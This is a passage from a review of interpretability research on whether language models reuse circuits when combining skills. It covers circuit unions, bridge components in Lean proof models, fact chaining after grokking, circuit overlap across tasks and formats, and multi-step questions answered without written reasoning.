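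The union of swap with repeat contains the entire repeat circuit, yet its accuracy on repeat is zero. It differs from the repeat circuit run alone in two ways: the extra components from the swap circuit are active, and the neurons outside the union are fixed at their averages on swap prompts instead of repeat prompts. Because the averages always come from the circuit named first, "swap with repeat" and "repeat with swap" are different systems that may behave differently. Two lists of components are therefore not enough to specify the system that joining them produces, or to predict its accuracy.

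The circuits also depend on how the researchers switch components off. When they replaced components' outputs with zeros instead of averages, the new circuit for an operation overlapped with the old one by 0.19 to 0.54. The repeat circuit's accuracy on copy fell from 90% to 1%, although the circuits found with zeros were often worse at their own tasks too.

The model also learned nested commands, such as reversing the echo of a string. These would allow a proper test of whether a composite mechanism can be predicted in advance, but the experiments do not include such a test because each circuit came from prompts that use only one operation.

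### Thirty-nine speech circuits

*CircuitTree* tried to make unions more reliable. It used HuBERT, a pretrained speech model, and recordings of 20 English speakers saying syllables with one consonant and one vowel, such as "ba" or "ab". There were 15 circuits for vowels and 24 for consonants, each of which detects one particular sound. To identify the vowel in a syllable, *CircuitTree* ran all 15 vowel circuits and chose the one whose confidence exceeded its own threshold by the most. This gave the right vowel 82.3% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the full model.

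Running 39 separate circuits is wasteful, so the researchers wanted to merge them. A plain union performed much worse than the separate circuits.

One problem was that the circuits differed in density. Some kept 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the union of two circuits behaved mostly like the denser one. The researchers corrected for this by scaling each circuit towards the geometric mean of the two densities. For example, if one circuit keeps 2% of the weights in some part of the network and another keeps 18%, the geometric mean is 6%, so the method multiplies the sparse circuit's contribution by three and divides the dense circuit's by the same factor.

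The other problem was interference, where a weight that one circuit needs can harm another. Scaling doesn't help with that. The researchers instead tried sharing one matrix of weights or connections at a time. They kept the shared version only if no sound's F1 score, which reflects both missed sounds and false alarms, fell by more than 0.02. Otherwise the circuits kept their own versions. Accuracy also depended on the order of merging. Adding vowels one at a time to a growing cluster gave 77.9%, while merging them into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on gave 81.8%.

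To transcribe a syllable, the system first uses a separate circuit to determine whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The merged vowel and consonant modules then identify the two sounds, and the program puts them in that order. The system got 64.8% of syllables right, compared with 66.0% without merging. 99.5% of the matrices were shared by at least some of the sounds, and 30.3% were shared by all of them.

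This is some evidence that small losses in the parts can mean a small loss in the whole, because the merging procedure measured accuracy only on single sounds, not on syllables. But the design made this result likely, because the researchers wrote the combination rule themselves and neither the vowel module nor the consonant module needs the other's output. A transcription is correct when the order, the vowel and the consonant are all correct, so there are few places where the interactions that make composites hard to predict could occur. The researchers still had to test every step of the merging, because nobody could tell in advance which matrices the circuits could safely share.

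The experiment also leaves open how HuBERT itself combines sounds. An engineer building something out of known circuits can choose and test the connections between them, whereas an auditor has to deal with whatever connections training has produced.

### Components that only the composite uses

Bridge components are the main worry for such an auditor because no catalogue of sub-task circuits includes them. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) measured how many there are in models that write proof steps in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

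Each prompt lists known facts and a goal, and the model has to write the next command. In a single-rule task, the goal might be "p and q", with proofs of p and q already available. The correct command joins the two proofs. Another single rule proves "p or q" from a proof of p alone. A composite goal might be "(p and q) or r", with no proof of r. The correct command then selects the left side of the "or" and proves it with the joined proofs of p and q. The experiment used four single-rule tasks and five composites. The names of the facts varied at random, and the prompts included irrelevant facts.

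The bridge fraction is the share of a composite's circuit made up of bridge components. Suppose the circuit for "(p and q) or r" has 40 components. Of these, 22 are in the circuit for "and", 14 are in the circuit for "or", and six are in both. The two known circuits cover 22 + 14 − 6 = 30 components, leaving ten bridge components and a bridge fraction of 10 / 40, or 0.25. If the catalogue covered all 40 components, the bridge fraction would be zero.

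Sheng and Fu used transformers with eight layers and about 416 million parameters. Some were dense, and others were sparse, meaning that training forced between 25% and 90% of the weights to stay at zero. Every model first learned from correct examples and then practised on composites through reinforcement learning. In the main comparison, the models differed in which tasks they had seen before this practice and in how varied the format of the prompts was:

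| Tasks seen before practice | Prompt formats | Composite accuracy after practice (%) | Gain from practice (points) | Bridge fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rules, then both kinds | Moderately varied | 68.47 | +24.64 | 0.343 |
| Single rules, then both kinds | Very varied | 78.00 | +31.27 | 0.161 |
| Composites only | Moderately varied | 50.56 | +14.20 | 0.021 |
| Composites only | Very varied | 57.80 | +18.11 | 0.028 |
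| Single rules only | Moderately varied | 4.27 | At most 4.27 | 0.054 |
| Single rules only | Very varied | 5.59 | At most 5.59 | 0.023 |

The two largest gains came with the two largest bridge fractions, but this is at most weak evidence that models get better at composites by building new components to connect the rules. The pattern depends on only two of the six conditions, as Sheng and Fu acknowledge, and between those two the larger gain came with the smaller bridge fraction. Models trained only on composites improved by 14 to 18 points with hardly any bridge components.

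The composite circuits were also large, including on average between 51% and 78% of the available components. If the single-rule circuits are similarly large, few components are left to count as bridges, whatever the model is doing. A low bridge fraction could then reflect the size of the circuits more than genuine reuse.

Removing the bridge components gives stronger evidence. Sheng and Fu did this in a model with 75% of its weights at zero, after reinforcement learning. They counted an answer as correct only if the model predicted every token of the command, given the correct tokens before it:

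| Composite goal | Bridge components removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or r | 3,726 | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| (p or q) and r | 3,080 | 0.995 | 0.940 |
| (p and q) or (r and s) | 20,415 | 0.990 | 0.460 |
| (p and q) and r | 6,675 | 0.995 | 0.405 |
| (p or q) or r | 20,509 | 0.975 | 0.295 |

Accuracy on the single rules stayed at 0.995 or above throughout. The bridge components in this model therefore matter for composites but hardly matter for single rules, so tests of the single rules would not have revealed that anything was missing.

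The two goals that use the same rule twice, as in "(p or q) or r", had the largest losses, while two of the goals that mix different rules lost only six or seven points. This is surprising, because one might expect a goal that repeats a rule to need the fewest new parts. As with the copy circuit that could not repeat, applying a skill twice can evidently require something that applying it once does not.

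The result doesn't hold for every model. Sheng and Fu ran the same test on three others: a dense model after reinforcement learning, and one dense and one sparse model before it. In nine of the 15 cases, removing the bridge components lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In the dense model after reinforcement learning, removing about 54,000 of them did not change accuracy on "(p or q) or r", which was only 0.300 to begin with. But accuracy on "(p and q) and r" fell from 0.995 to zero in both models tested before reinforcement learning. The number of bridge components is therefore a poor guide to how much a composite depends on them.

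In the sparse model with reinforcement learning, the researchers also removed sets of non-bridge components matched to sets of bridge components in size, type and layer. This reduced performance on the composites to almost nothing and cut accuracy on the single rules to 0.41 or less, so the composites need the shared components as well.

The experiment that comes closest to predicting a composite from its parts kept only the circuits for the relevant single rules and switched off everything else, including the bridge components. The models then made about 92% as many correct predictions on composites as before. In the controls, keeping the circuits for the wrong single rules preserved 72–77% of the correct predictions, and keeping random components preserved about 30%, so most of the 92% doesn't depend on having the right rules. Sheng and Fu think the wrong circuits may do so well because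 they include components that handle the tasks' common format.

The 92% is also hard to reconcile with the sparse model's average accuracy on composites after the bridge removals, which was only about 61% even though more of the network was still running. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the 92% is an average over three training runs and the removals come from one run with its own evaluation. Interactions between components could also explain the gap, because switching off some components can do more damage than switching off those components and many others.

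The models' skills were narrow. After reinforcement learning, models trained with a single prompt format, first on single rules and then on both kinds of task, averaged 95.8% accuracy on familiar kinds of prompts. Their accuracy fell to 2.9% when the prompt stated the goal before the facts, and to 0.4% on deeper proofs, which combine the same rules in more layers. Someone who knew that the models could apply each rule and join two of them would probably have predicted much higher accuracy. That prediction would have failed because "knows the rule for and" overstated what the models had learned.

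### A measure of overlap that depends on ties

Sheng and Fu also found that a seemingly strong measurement of overlap came almost entirely from a technical detail. They asked whether the dense model and the sparse one use the same attention heads for a task. They ranked each model's 1,024 heads by how many of the circuit's connections pass through them, then calculated the overlap between the two top-ten lists.

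The average overlap was 0.666, about what eight shared heads out of ten would give (8 / 12 = 0.667). Most of this overlap came from how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program chose whichever came first in its numbering. The numbering was the same for both models, so the program tended to choose the same heads from both. When the researchers broke ties at random, keeping the same models, circuits and scores, the overlap dropped to 0.028, or about half a shared head per comparison.

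The researchers also ranked the heads by how much the model's error grew when they replaced each head's output. The overlap was then 0.006, close to the average of about 0.005 for two random lists of ten heads. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, also close to the 0.155 expected from random selection weighted by the groups' scores.

This comparison was between two models on the same task, but studies of reuse across tasks in one model use the same kind of score. In those studies too, a high overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers handled ties and how much overlap they would get by chance.

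### Facts stored in the wrong layer

The experiments described so far all compare sets of components. Older experiments examined where in the network each step takes place, and they give a more specific explanation of why some composites fail. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, 20 for each entity. The facts were similar to "Barack's wife is Michelle" or "Michelle was born in 1964". The composite task was to chain two facts and answer immediately, as in "Barack's wife was born in…".

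The training data included every fact on its own, along with many two-step questions, but none of those questions used a reserved 5% of the facts. This allowed two kinds of new question. Some chained ordinary facts in pairings absent from training, and others chained reserved facts, which the model had learned only individually.

After about 14,000 steps of training, the model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but at most 9.2% of the new questions about ordinary facts. The researchers kept training the model for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on these new questions rose to nearly 100%. Improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. On questions about reserved facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps. The model had learned both facts needed for each of these questions, so its compositionality gap on them was 100%,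 even though it could chain other facts like them.

The researchers found the reason by patching activations and decoding what the model represented at each layer. In their eight-layer model, the lower layers look up the first fact, and by layer 5 the model represents Michelle. The upper layers then look up when she was born. Because information in a transformer flows only upwards, the upper layers can't use facts stored below them and need a second copy of the fact about Michelle's birth. Storing this copy reduces the training loss only if the fact appears as the second step of some training question, and reserved facts never do. For reserved facts, the model still finds the intermediate answer, but its upper layers don't contain the fact needed for the second step.

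In a different task, the model had to compare two entities, for example by saying which of two people is younger. This also requires two facts, and the researchers again kept some facts out of the training comparisons. This time the model learned to use those facts in comparisons. Its lower layers look up both ages in parallel and its upper layers only compare them, so a single copy of each fact is enough.

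Seen from the outside, both tasks consist of retrieving two facts and combining them. A map of where the model stores and uses its facts explains why it succeeds at one and fails at the other. Wang and colleagues drew this map after seeing the results, then tested their explanation by making the first four layers and the last four use the same weights, so that a fact stored in one half would be available in the other. As the explanation implied, this model did learn to chain reserved facts, though much more slowly than ordinary ones. This is one of the closest cases to an advance prediction from mechanism among the experiments in artificial settings described here, although the prediction concerns the effect of changing the architecture, not the behaviour of a finished model.

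He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, followed this up with models that share weights between layers, using a similar world of 40,000 facts. Their model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. It needed roughly 200,000 more before it consistently formed the right intermediate answer for reserved facts, and it used that answer reliably only after a million steps. In between, a researcher who found "Michelle" in the middle layers might well have expected a correct birth year, but the model could not yet reliably use "Michelle" to produce one.

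The researchers then added training questions that used each reserved fact both as a first step and as a second step, and the model learned much faster. Within 300,000 training steps, all its correct answers about chains of reserved facts went through the intermediate answer. When they instead added only questions that used reserved facts as the second step, the model's accuracy also rose, late in training as in ordinary grokking, but its answers did not go through the correct intermediate answer. The two models had similar accuracy on the test questions.

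He and colleagues then taught the models 2,000 new facts. Models that used the intermediate answer could immediately chain a new fact with an old one, provided the new fact came first. The model that bypassed the intermediate answer memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Knowing the mechanism would have helped to predict this difference, which was not apparent from the earlier test scores.

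But even the models with the right mechanism failed when the new fact came second. They formed the correct intermediate answer but could not use it to retrieve the new fact without much more training or many more examples. This counts against the explanation based on storage, because these models use the same weights in different layers, so one copy of a fact should have been enough for both steps. Someone relying on the map of where facts are stored would have correctly predicted success with new facts in first position, but would also have wrongly predicted success in second position.

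## Whether pretrained language models reuse circuits across tasks

A pretrained language model learns many tasks from ordinary text, and nobody chooses its sub-tasks in advance. Researchers therefore have to examine the trained model to find out whether it uses the same components for several tasks.

### Names and coloured objects

Much of the work on this question builds on an experiment with GPT-2 Medium by Merullo and colleagues. They began with a task that other researchers had already explained in GPT-2 small. The prompt mentions that Matthew and Robert had fun at school, and ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The right continuation is "Matthew", the indirect object, and GPT-2 Medium always prefers it to "Robert". The circuit has three main steps:

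1. Some attention heads detect that "Robert" appears twice.
2. Three inhibition heads pass on a signal that steers later heads away from "Robert".
3. Mover heads attend to the names and copy the one that gets the most attention, which is now "Matthew".

A further head, the negative mover, lowers the score of whatever word it attends to, which in this task is "Robert".

The researchers then studied a task that looks quite different. The prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. Here too, the circuit starts by detecting a repeated word ("pencil") and ends with mover heads copying something from the list. In the middle step, however, three "content gatherer" heads bring the object named in the question to the final position. The repeated word therefore steers the mover heads' attention towards the right item, whereas in the earlier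 task it steered their attention away from the wrong one. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 belong to both, an overlap of 0.78.

GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads could help by steering the mover heads away from the wrong colours. They are active, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to an earlier example, so their signal is noisy and slightly harmful. The negative mover head is mostly inactive.

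Merullo and colleagues reasoned that these four heads would do the same job here as in the name task if given the right input. They forced each head to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7% without causing new mistakes. As expected from the name circuit, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

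The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters used the correct answers to decide what the heads should attend to. A head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to will help if it is made to attend to the wrong colours. The change in the mover heads is better evidence, because the experimenters adjusted only the earlier heads and had already worked out from a different task how the mover heads would respond.

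The gains were also not additive. Adjusting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5% accuracy and adjusting only the negative mover gave 78.1%, so adding the two gains would predict 110% for adjusting both.

This is a prediction from one task to another, but it is about the effect of an intervention. Someone who knew only the name circuit would probably have overestimated how well GPT-2 Medium would answer questions about colours, since the model has heads for suppressing wrong options. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use. The content gatherers are mostly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. If they are right, the problem resembles the one with facts stored in the wrong layer.

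An overlap of 0.78 is probably not typical either. The researchers chose the colour task because it seemed to need the same strategy as the name task. Only three of the 18 components in the circuit for giving a plausible end year for a war were also in the name circuit. For naming capital cities, four of the 16 components were. All four were mover heads, which the researchers had expected because this task also ends with copying out a piece of information.

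The overlap also shrank in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the most direct influence on the output in each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. However, several of the important heads for the name task in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads in the colour task. A prediction that the model would copy from a list using mover heads would therefore have been correct in every size of GPT-2, but it would have failed in GPT-2 XL if it had named particular heads.

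### The same sum in digits, words and code

Keeping the task fixed and changing only how it is written is simpler than comparing two tasks, because there is always some doubt about how similar two tasks are. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models 2,000 additions and subtractions, such as 44 + 22, in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each model and format, they defined the circuit as the 1% of MLP neurons that most influenced the model's answers.

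| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Average overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 | | |
| English | 36.4 | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9 | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8 | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.005, so all three figures are well above chance. They are still low. An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the neurons in the English circuit are also in the circuit for digits.

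Models whose circuits for sums in digits and sums in words overlapped more were better at sums in words, at least in English and Spanish. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only 13 models. The ranking of the languages is firmer evidence, because in every model English overlapped most with digits, followed by Spanish and then Italian, and accuracy followed the same order.

For each individual sum, the researchers also added up the influence on the answer of all the neurons in the circuit for digits. The model almost never got the sum right when this total was low, and it still often failed, though less often, when the total was high. Low use of the circuit therefore predicts failure better than high use predicts success. This makes sense if the circuit is more or less necessary for the calculation but the model also has to read the number words correctly and write the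 result in the right language.

Some of this asymmetry may reflect how often the models fail. In Italian, always predicting failure would be right about 93% of the time for the median model. Still, the models used the circuit more for correct sums than for incorrect ones, and the difference was significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and nine in Italian.

The model's uncertainty about its next token, a simpler signal, predicted correctness at least as well as its use of the circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English and 20.4% in Spanish, while circuit use accounted for 11.0% and 5.3%. Using both signals gave better predictions than using either alone, so circuit use adds some information beyond uncertainty.

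Neither signal gives an advance prediction in the sense used here. To measure how much a model uses the circuit on a sum, researchers have to run the model on that sum and on a version with plus and minus swapped. The method can flag answers that are probably wrong without an answer key, but it can't be used to predict how the model will handle a kind of question it hasn't yet been given.

Another study suggests that a model may have the right neurons for a calculation even when it gets the answer wrong. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested three Llama models on one-step calculations written as symbols, Python code or short word problems. They looked for later-layer MLP neurons that were important in all three formats. In the largest model, they took calculations that it got right as code or word problems but wrong as symbols, and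 copied the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from the use of a different circuit. The repairs may make the formats seem to share more of the calculation than they do. By layer 19, a simple classifier can usually read the answer from the residual stream at the final position, and many of the copied neurons are from later layers, so some of them may only carry the finished answer. The result shows that the formats share a way of producing the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they share a way of calculating it.

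### Whether a task's circuit contains its sub-tasks

To calculate 6 + 2 × 5, a person first works out that the multiplication comes first. If models do the same, the circuit for calculation should contain a circuit for finding the first operation. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found separate circuits for several tasks of this kind in five models:

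- calculating the value of an expression;
- parsing it, which here means naming the part to calculate first;
- spelling it out in words without calculating anything;
- solving word problems from a school mathematics test.

They measured how faithful each circuit was on every task. The results for Qwen3-8B are below, with a circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects as a comparison:

| Circuit | Calculating | Parsing | Spelling out | Word problems |
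|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Parsing | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

The word-problem circuit is as faithful on calculation as the calculation circuit. We would expect this if the word-problem circuit contained the calculation circuit, but it doesn't prove containment, because more than one circuit can be faithful on the same task. The pattern is also weaker in Gemma-2-2B, where the word-problem circuit scores 0.31 on calculation and the calculation circuit scores 0.41.

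The parsing circuit, by contrast, does no better on calculation than the circuit for verb agreement, and the calculation circuit is only slightly better at parsing than the verb circuit is. Kisako and colleagues infer that the parsing circuit plays no part in ordinary arithmetic. They suggest that the models may handle several terms at once or rely on memorised rules of thumb. Yet Qwen3-8B parsed every expression correctly when asked to and calculated 90.8% of them correctly, so someone who saw these results might well have assumed that it used parsing to calculate.

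These comparisons call for caution, partly because the measurements cover only the first token of each answer. In the parsing task, for example, the model only has to produce the "2" of "2 × 5". Qwen3-8B also solved only 36.8% of the word problems. The word-problem circuit comes from comparing prompts that differ only in their numbers, so it could be missing components that track the story but don't respond to the numbers.

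Even with these limits, the results suggest that a seemingly obvious list of sub-tasks may include one that the model can perform but doesn't use in the composite task. A prediction based on that list would include the wrong components, even if each sub-task's circuit was identified accurately.

### Changing the prompt or the medium

A circuit may not even carry over to a different version of its own task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four standard tasks by changing the grammar, changing the number of people or objects, or replacing names with letters. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, paired related variants, and checked whether each circuit stayed faithful on the other variant's prompts.

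Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. One-way transfer could mean that one variant requires everything the other does plus something more, much as the circuit for repeating a string could also copy one, but the circuit for copying could not repeat one. It could also mean that the two mechanisms only share some parts.

In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Most people would call this task one skill, and a researcher who had tested only short lists would probably have catalogued it as one.

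Overlap was a weak predictor of which circuits would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. Very low overlap may suggest that a circuit will not transfer, but an overlap of about 0.55 does not show whether it will work on the other variant.

The similarity of two prompts also doesn't reliably predict whether a model will use the same heads for both. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) studied how Pythia-410M responds to the numbers of two symbols, B and C, in a long sequence. Heads chosen on these artificial prompts also mattered when the model judged which of two claims had more written reports supporting it. Switching off eight of them lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.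 But when only the order of the symbols changed, patching the heads chosen for one order sometimes reproduced most of the effect in another and sometimes left a bigger error than not patching at all.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the circuits that three vision-language models use for text and image versions of five tasks. In one task, the model counts how often an object appears in a list of words or in a picture. On average, the text and image circuits for a task shared only 18% of their components, after correction for chance.

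Nikankin and colleagues then split each circuit into three parts. One processes the list or picture, one processes the question, and one produces the answer. The text and image circuits shared only 12% of the components that process the question, but swapping these parts between the circuits made little difference to faithfulness. The same was true of the parts that produce the answer. Swapping the parts that process the list or picture did much more damage. Two sets of components can therefore be interchangeable even if they share few members, so a low overlap doesn't show that a model solves two tasks in different ways.

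The models were also less accurate on images. Their representations of an image came to resemble those of the matching text only in the later layers, which, as with the coloured objects, was too late for the rest of the model to make full use of them. When the researchers copied these later representations back into earlier layers, about a third of the accuracy gap disappeared.

### Several circuits for one task

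All these comparisons assume that a task has only one circuit, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives strong evidence against this. The researchers found a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any of its connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time when run alone. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%, which is close to chance. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

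The researchers regard these circuits as alternative mechanisms that are all active when the model runs normally, but one of their own measurements casts doubt on this. Removing the first circuit from the full model cut accuracy to 46.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names, even though more than 92% of the second circuit was still in place. The missing part might be essential. If it isn't, the second circuit can do the task when everything else is switched off but not when the rest of the damaged network is running, which makes it hard to call it an independent mechanism.

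The same study reports an interaction between connections in a pretrained model. The smallest circuit has three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to one late attention head, and on to the output. Alone, it gets 86.7% of prompts right. In the full model, cutting any one of these connections leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Adding the separate effects predicts an accuracy of about 99.7% after cutting two, but the actual accuracy is about 31%.

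Different circuits can perform a task in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and ran each circuit search three times, which gave 75 circuits.

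The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and the ones for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one kind of token generally helped with other kinds. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most of the circuits gave at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. Makou and colleagues also built small models that did use different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. So the failure to find such a difference in the Pythia models is probably not just a flaw in the method.

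This seems to conflict with the 11 shared connections in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, but the two studies searched differently, and the number of shared connections found depends partly on the method. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* got 11 by deliberately searching for circuits with little overlap and replacing everything outside them with zeros. It also tried the older search method that Makou and colleagues use, replacing outputs with activity from another prompt, and then 174 of 608 connections appeared in every run.

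The choice of test also affects how accurate a circuit appears. Makou and colleagues compared a strict test, which keeps only the connections that the search selected, with a looser one, which keeps every outgoing connection from any component where a selected connection starts. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher on the looser test, so a circuit that passes it may rely heavily on connections that the search did not select.

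Comparing a composite's circuit with the circuits for its parts requires a baseline. If the circuit for Spanish antonyms has ten bridge components, a second search on the antonym task alone might also turn up ten components that the first search did not find. Before concluding that the composite needs something extra, a researcher should check how much circuits vary across repeated searches on the same task.

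### Circuit stability

One way to avoid arbitrary decisions about which components belong to a circuit is to give every connection a score. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines the score of a connection e on a sub-task s as

c_s(e) = average of (error without e − error with e)

where the average is over problems of that kind. A high score means that the model does much worse without the connection. To compare two sub-tasks, Sun ranks all the connections by their scores on each and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. A model's circuit is stable over a task if this correlation is high, on average, for pairs of its sub-tasks. The idea is that a model with one general method should rely on the same connections throughout, while a model with a patchwork of methods should not.

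Sun tested this on addition in Gemma-2-2B. The first and second numbers each had between one and eight digits, which gave 64 sub-tasks. With a correlation of 0.6 as the cut-off, these fell into roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same number of digits;
- they differ by one digit;
- the first number is longer;
- the second number is longer;
- the second number has a single digit.

In Gemma-2-2B, 12,345 + 67 and 67 + 12,345 belong to different families, although a model that understood addition would treat them alike. The model is more accurate when the longer number comes first, and for some pairs of lengths, swapping the numbers changes accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy also drops steeply between some neighbouring sub-tasks in different families, such as adding two six-digit numbers and adding a six-digit number to a seven-digit one.

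Within a family, accuracy declines more smoothly as the numbers get longer. Sun could describe this decline with curves based on the number of simpler sums in a problem and the error rate on each. This is close to the naive method of multiplying success rates, and it suggests that this method might be reasonable when the model uses much the same circuit for long problems as for short ones. But Sun fitted the curves to accuracies already measured, so they still need to be tested on new problems.

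A change of circuit can be a good or bad sign, depending on whether the task requires one. Sun also gave a small model called phi-1.5 logical expressions made of "true", "false" and operators such as "not". If "not" is the only operator, adding brackets never changes the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40%. With both "not" and "and", brackets can change the answer, so a good model should process expressions with and without them differently. Phi-1.5 did, and its performance held up better.

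Circuit stability can suggest where a model's performance is likely to break down, so it is more useful than a single overlap score. However, the evidence comes from a few tasks, and the results depend on how the researcher divides each task. The boundaries between families also depend on the cut-off. At 0.4, all 64 kinds of addition form one family, and as the cut-off approaches 1, each kind becomes its own family.

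### Shared parts and joined parts

Sometimes nearly all the connections in a new circuit are already in known ones. Rai and colleagues ran a circuit search in Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of sums and questions about the contents of boxes. Each task's own circuit was nearly useless on the other task, with a faithfulness of −0.17 for the sum circuit on boxes and 0.12 for the box circuit on sums. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the two separate circuits, and 98% of its connections were in at least one of them.

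But each prompt in the mixture involved only one of the tasks, so the model never had to work out a sum and then use the result to choose a box. The experiment therefore has the same limitation as weight disentanglement, because it doesn't test whether the model can use the result of one skill in performing the other.

The overlap of 0.78 between the indirect-object and colour circuits is little help in predicting how easily a model could combine them. A combined task could use a prompt in which Matthew has a blue box, Robert has a red one, and Robert gives a ring to the other person. The model has to find the recipient and then look up the colour of his box. The circuits for these two steps share 25 heads, which might make the combination easy, since most of the parts are familiar and already work together. The sharing might also make it hard, because an attention head runs only once at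 each token position. A mover head therefore cannot copy "Matthew" and then, at the same position, use that result to find and copy "blue". The model would have to do the first step at an earlier position or find another set of heads for one of the steps.

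## Two-step questions answered without written reasoning

A question such as "In what year was the director of *Cape Fear* born?" is one of the simplest natural cases in which a model has to use the result of one skill in another. It has to get from the film to Martin Scorsese, then from Scorsese to 1942. Researchers can test each step separately, and they can make the model answer without written reasoning, so that any combining of the steps has to happen inside the network.

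### How often the chain fails

Khandelwal and Pavlick gave language models 18 two-step tasks. These included giving antonyms in three foreign languages, giving the birth years of directors, naming the capital of the country where a landmark stands, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The researchers then looked only at the examples for which a model got each step right when tested on it separately. Multiplying the success rates of the steps would predict no failures on these examples, but the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed on between 20% and 100% of them, depending on the task.

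Success on the steps also did not predict which composites would work. Across the tasks, the share of examples in which the model got every step right was uncorrelated (r² = 0.00) with the share in which it got every step and the composite right. This is surprising because the second group is part of the first, so the two shares should rise together even if the model joined steps at random.

The compositionality gap shrinks in larger models, but with diminishing returns. On four selected tasks, it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), and from 74% to 49% between the smallest and largest OLMo 2 models. It did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the instruction-tuned version of the largest.

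Some of these failures probably have little to do with combining steps. The prompts give worked examples but never state the rule, so a model may fail because it has not worked out the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model came much closer to closing it.

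### Examples of the separate skills

Liu and colleagues found that showing a model examples of each separate skill usually made it worse at combining them. In one of their tasks, an asterisk before two words means "replace each with its opposite", so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash after two words means "swap them", so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". The composite uses both symbols, so "* Eager Proud #" becomes "Humble Listless". Examples of the composite helped, but when the researchers raised the number of examples of each separate skill from two to 30, Llama-13B's average accuracy on their composite tasks fell by 7.5%.

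The wrong answers suggest why. The more examples of opposites a prompt contained, the more often the models replaced the words with their opposites without swapping them. They seemed to treat the query as another instance of whichever examples it resembled, with resemblance depending mostly on the symbols. When the researchers used unrelated symbols in the composite examples and the query, extra examples of the separate skills made almost no difference.

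Writing out the intermediate step in the composite examples didn't reliably help either, because a model could still attach a skill to the wrong step. Liu and colleagues got better results by rewriting each simple example as a composite example with a placeholder for the missing step, which showed the model where in the chain each skill belonged. Most of the models are small or old by now, so current ones may make this mistake less often. Still, these models had working examples of both parts and lacked only information about how the parts fit together.

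### Reading the intermediate answer

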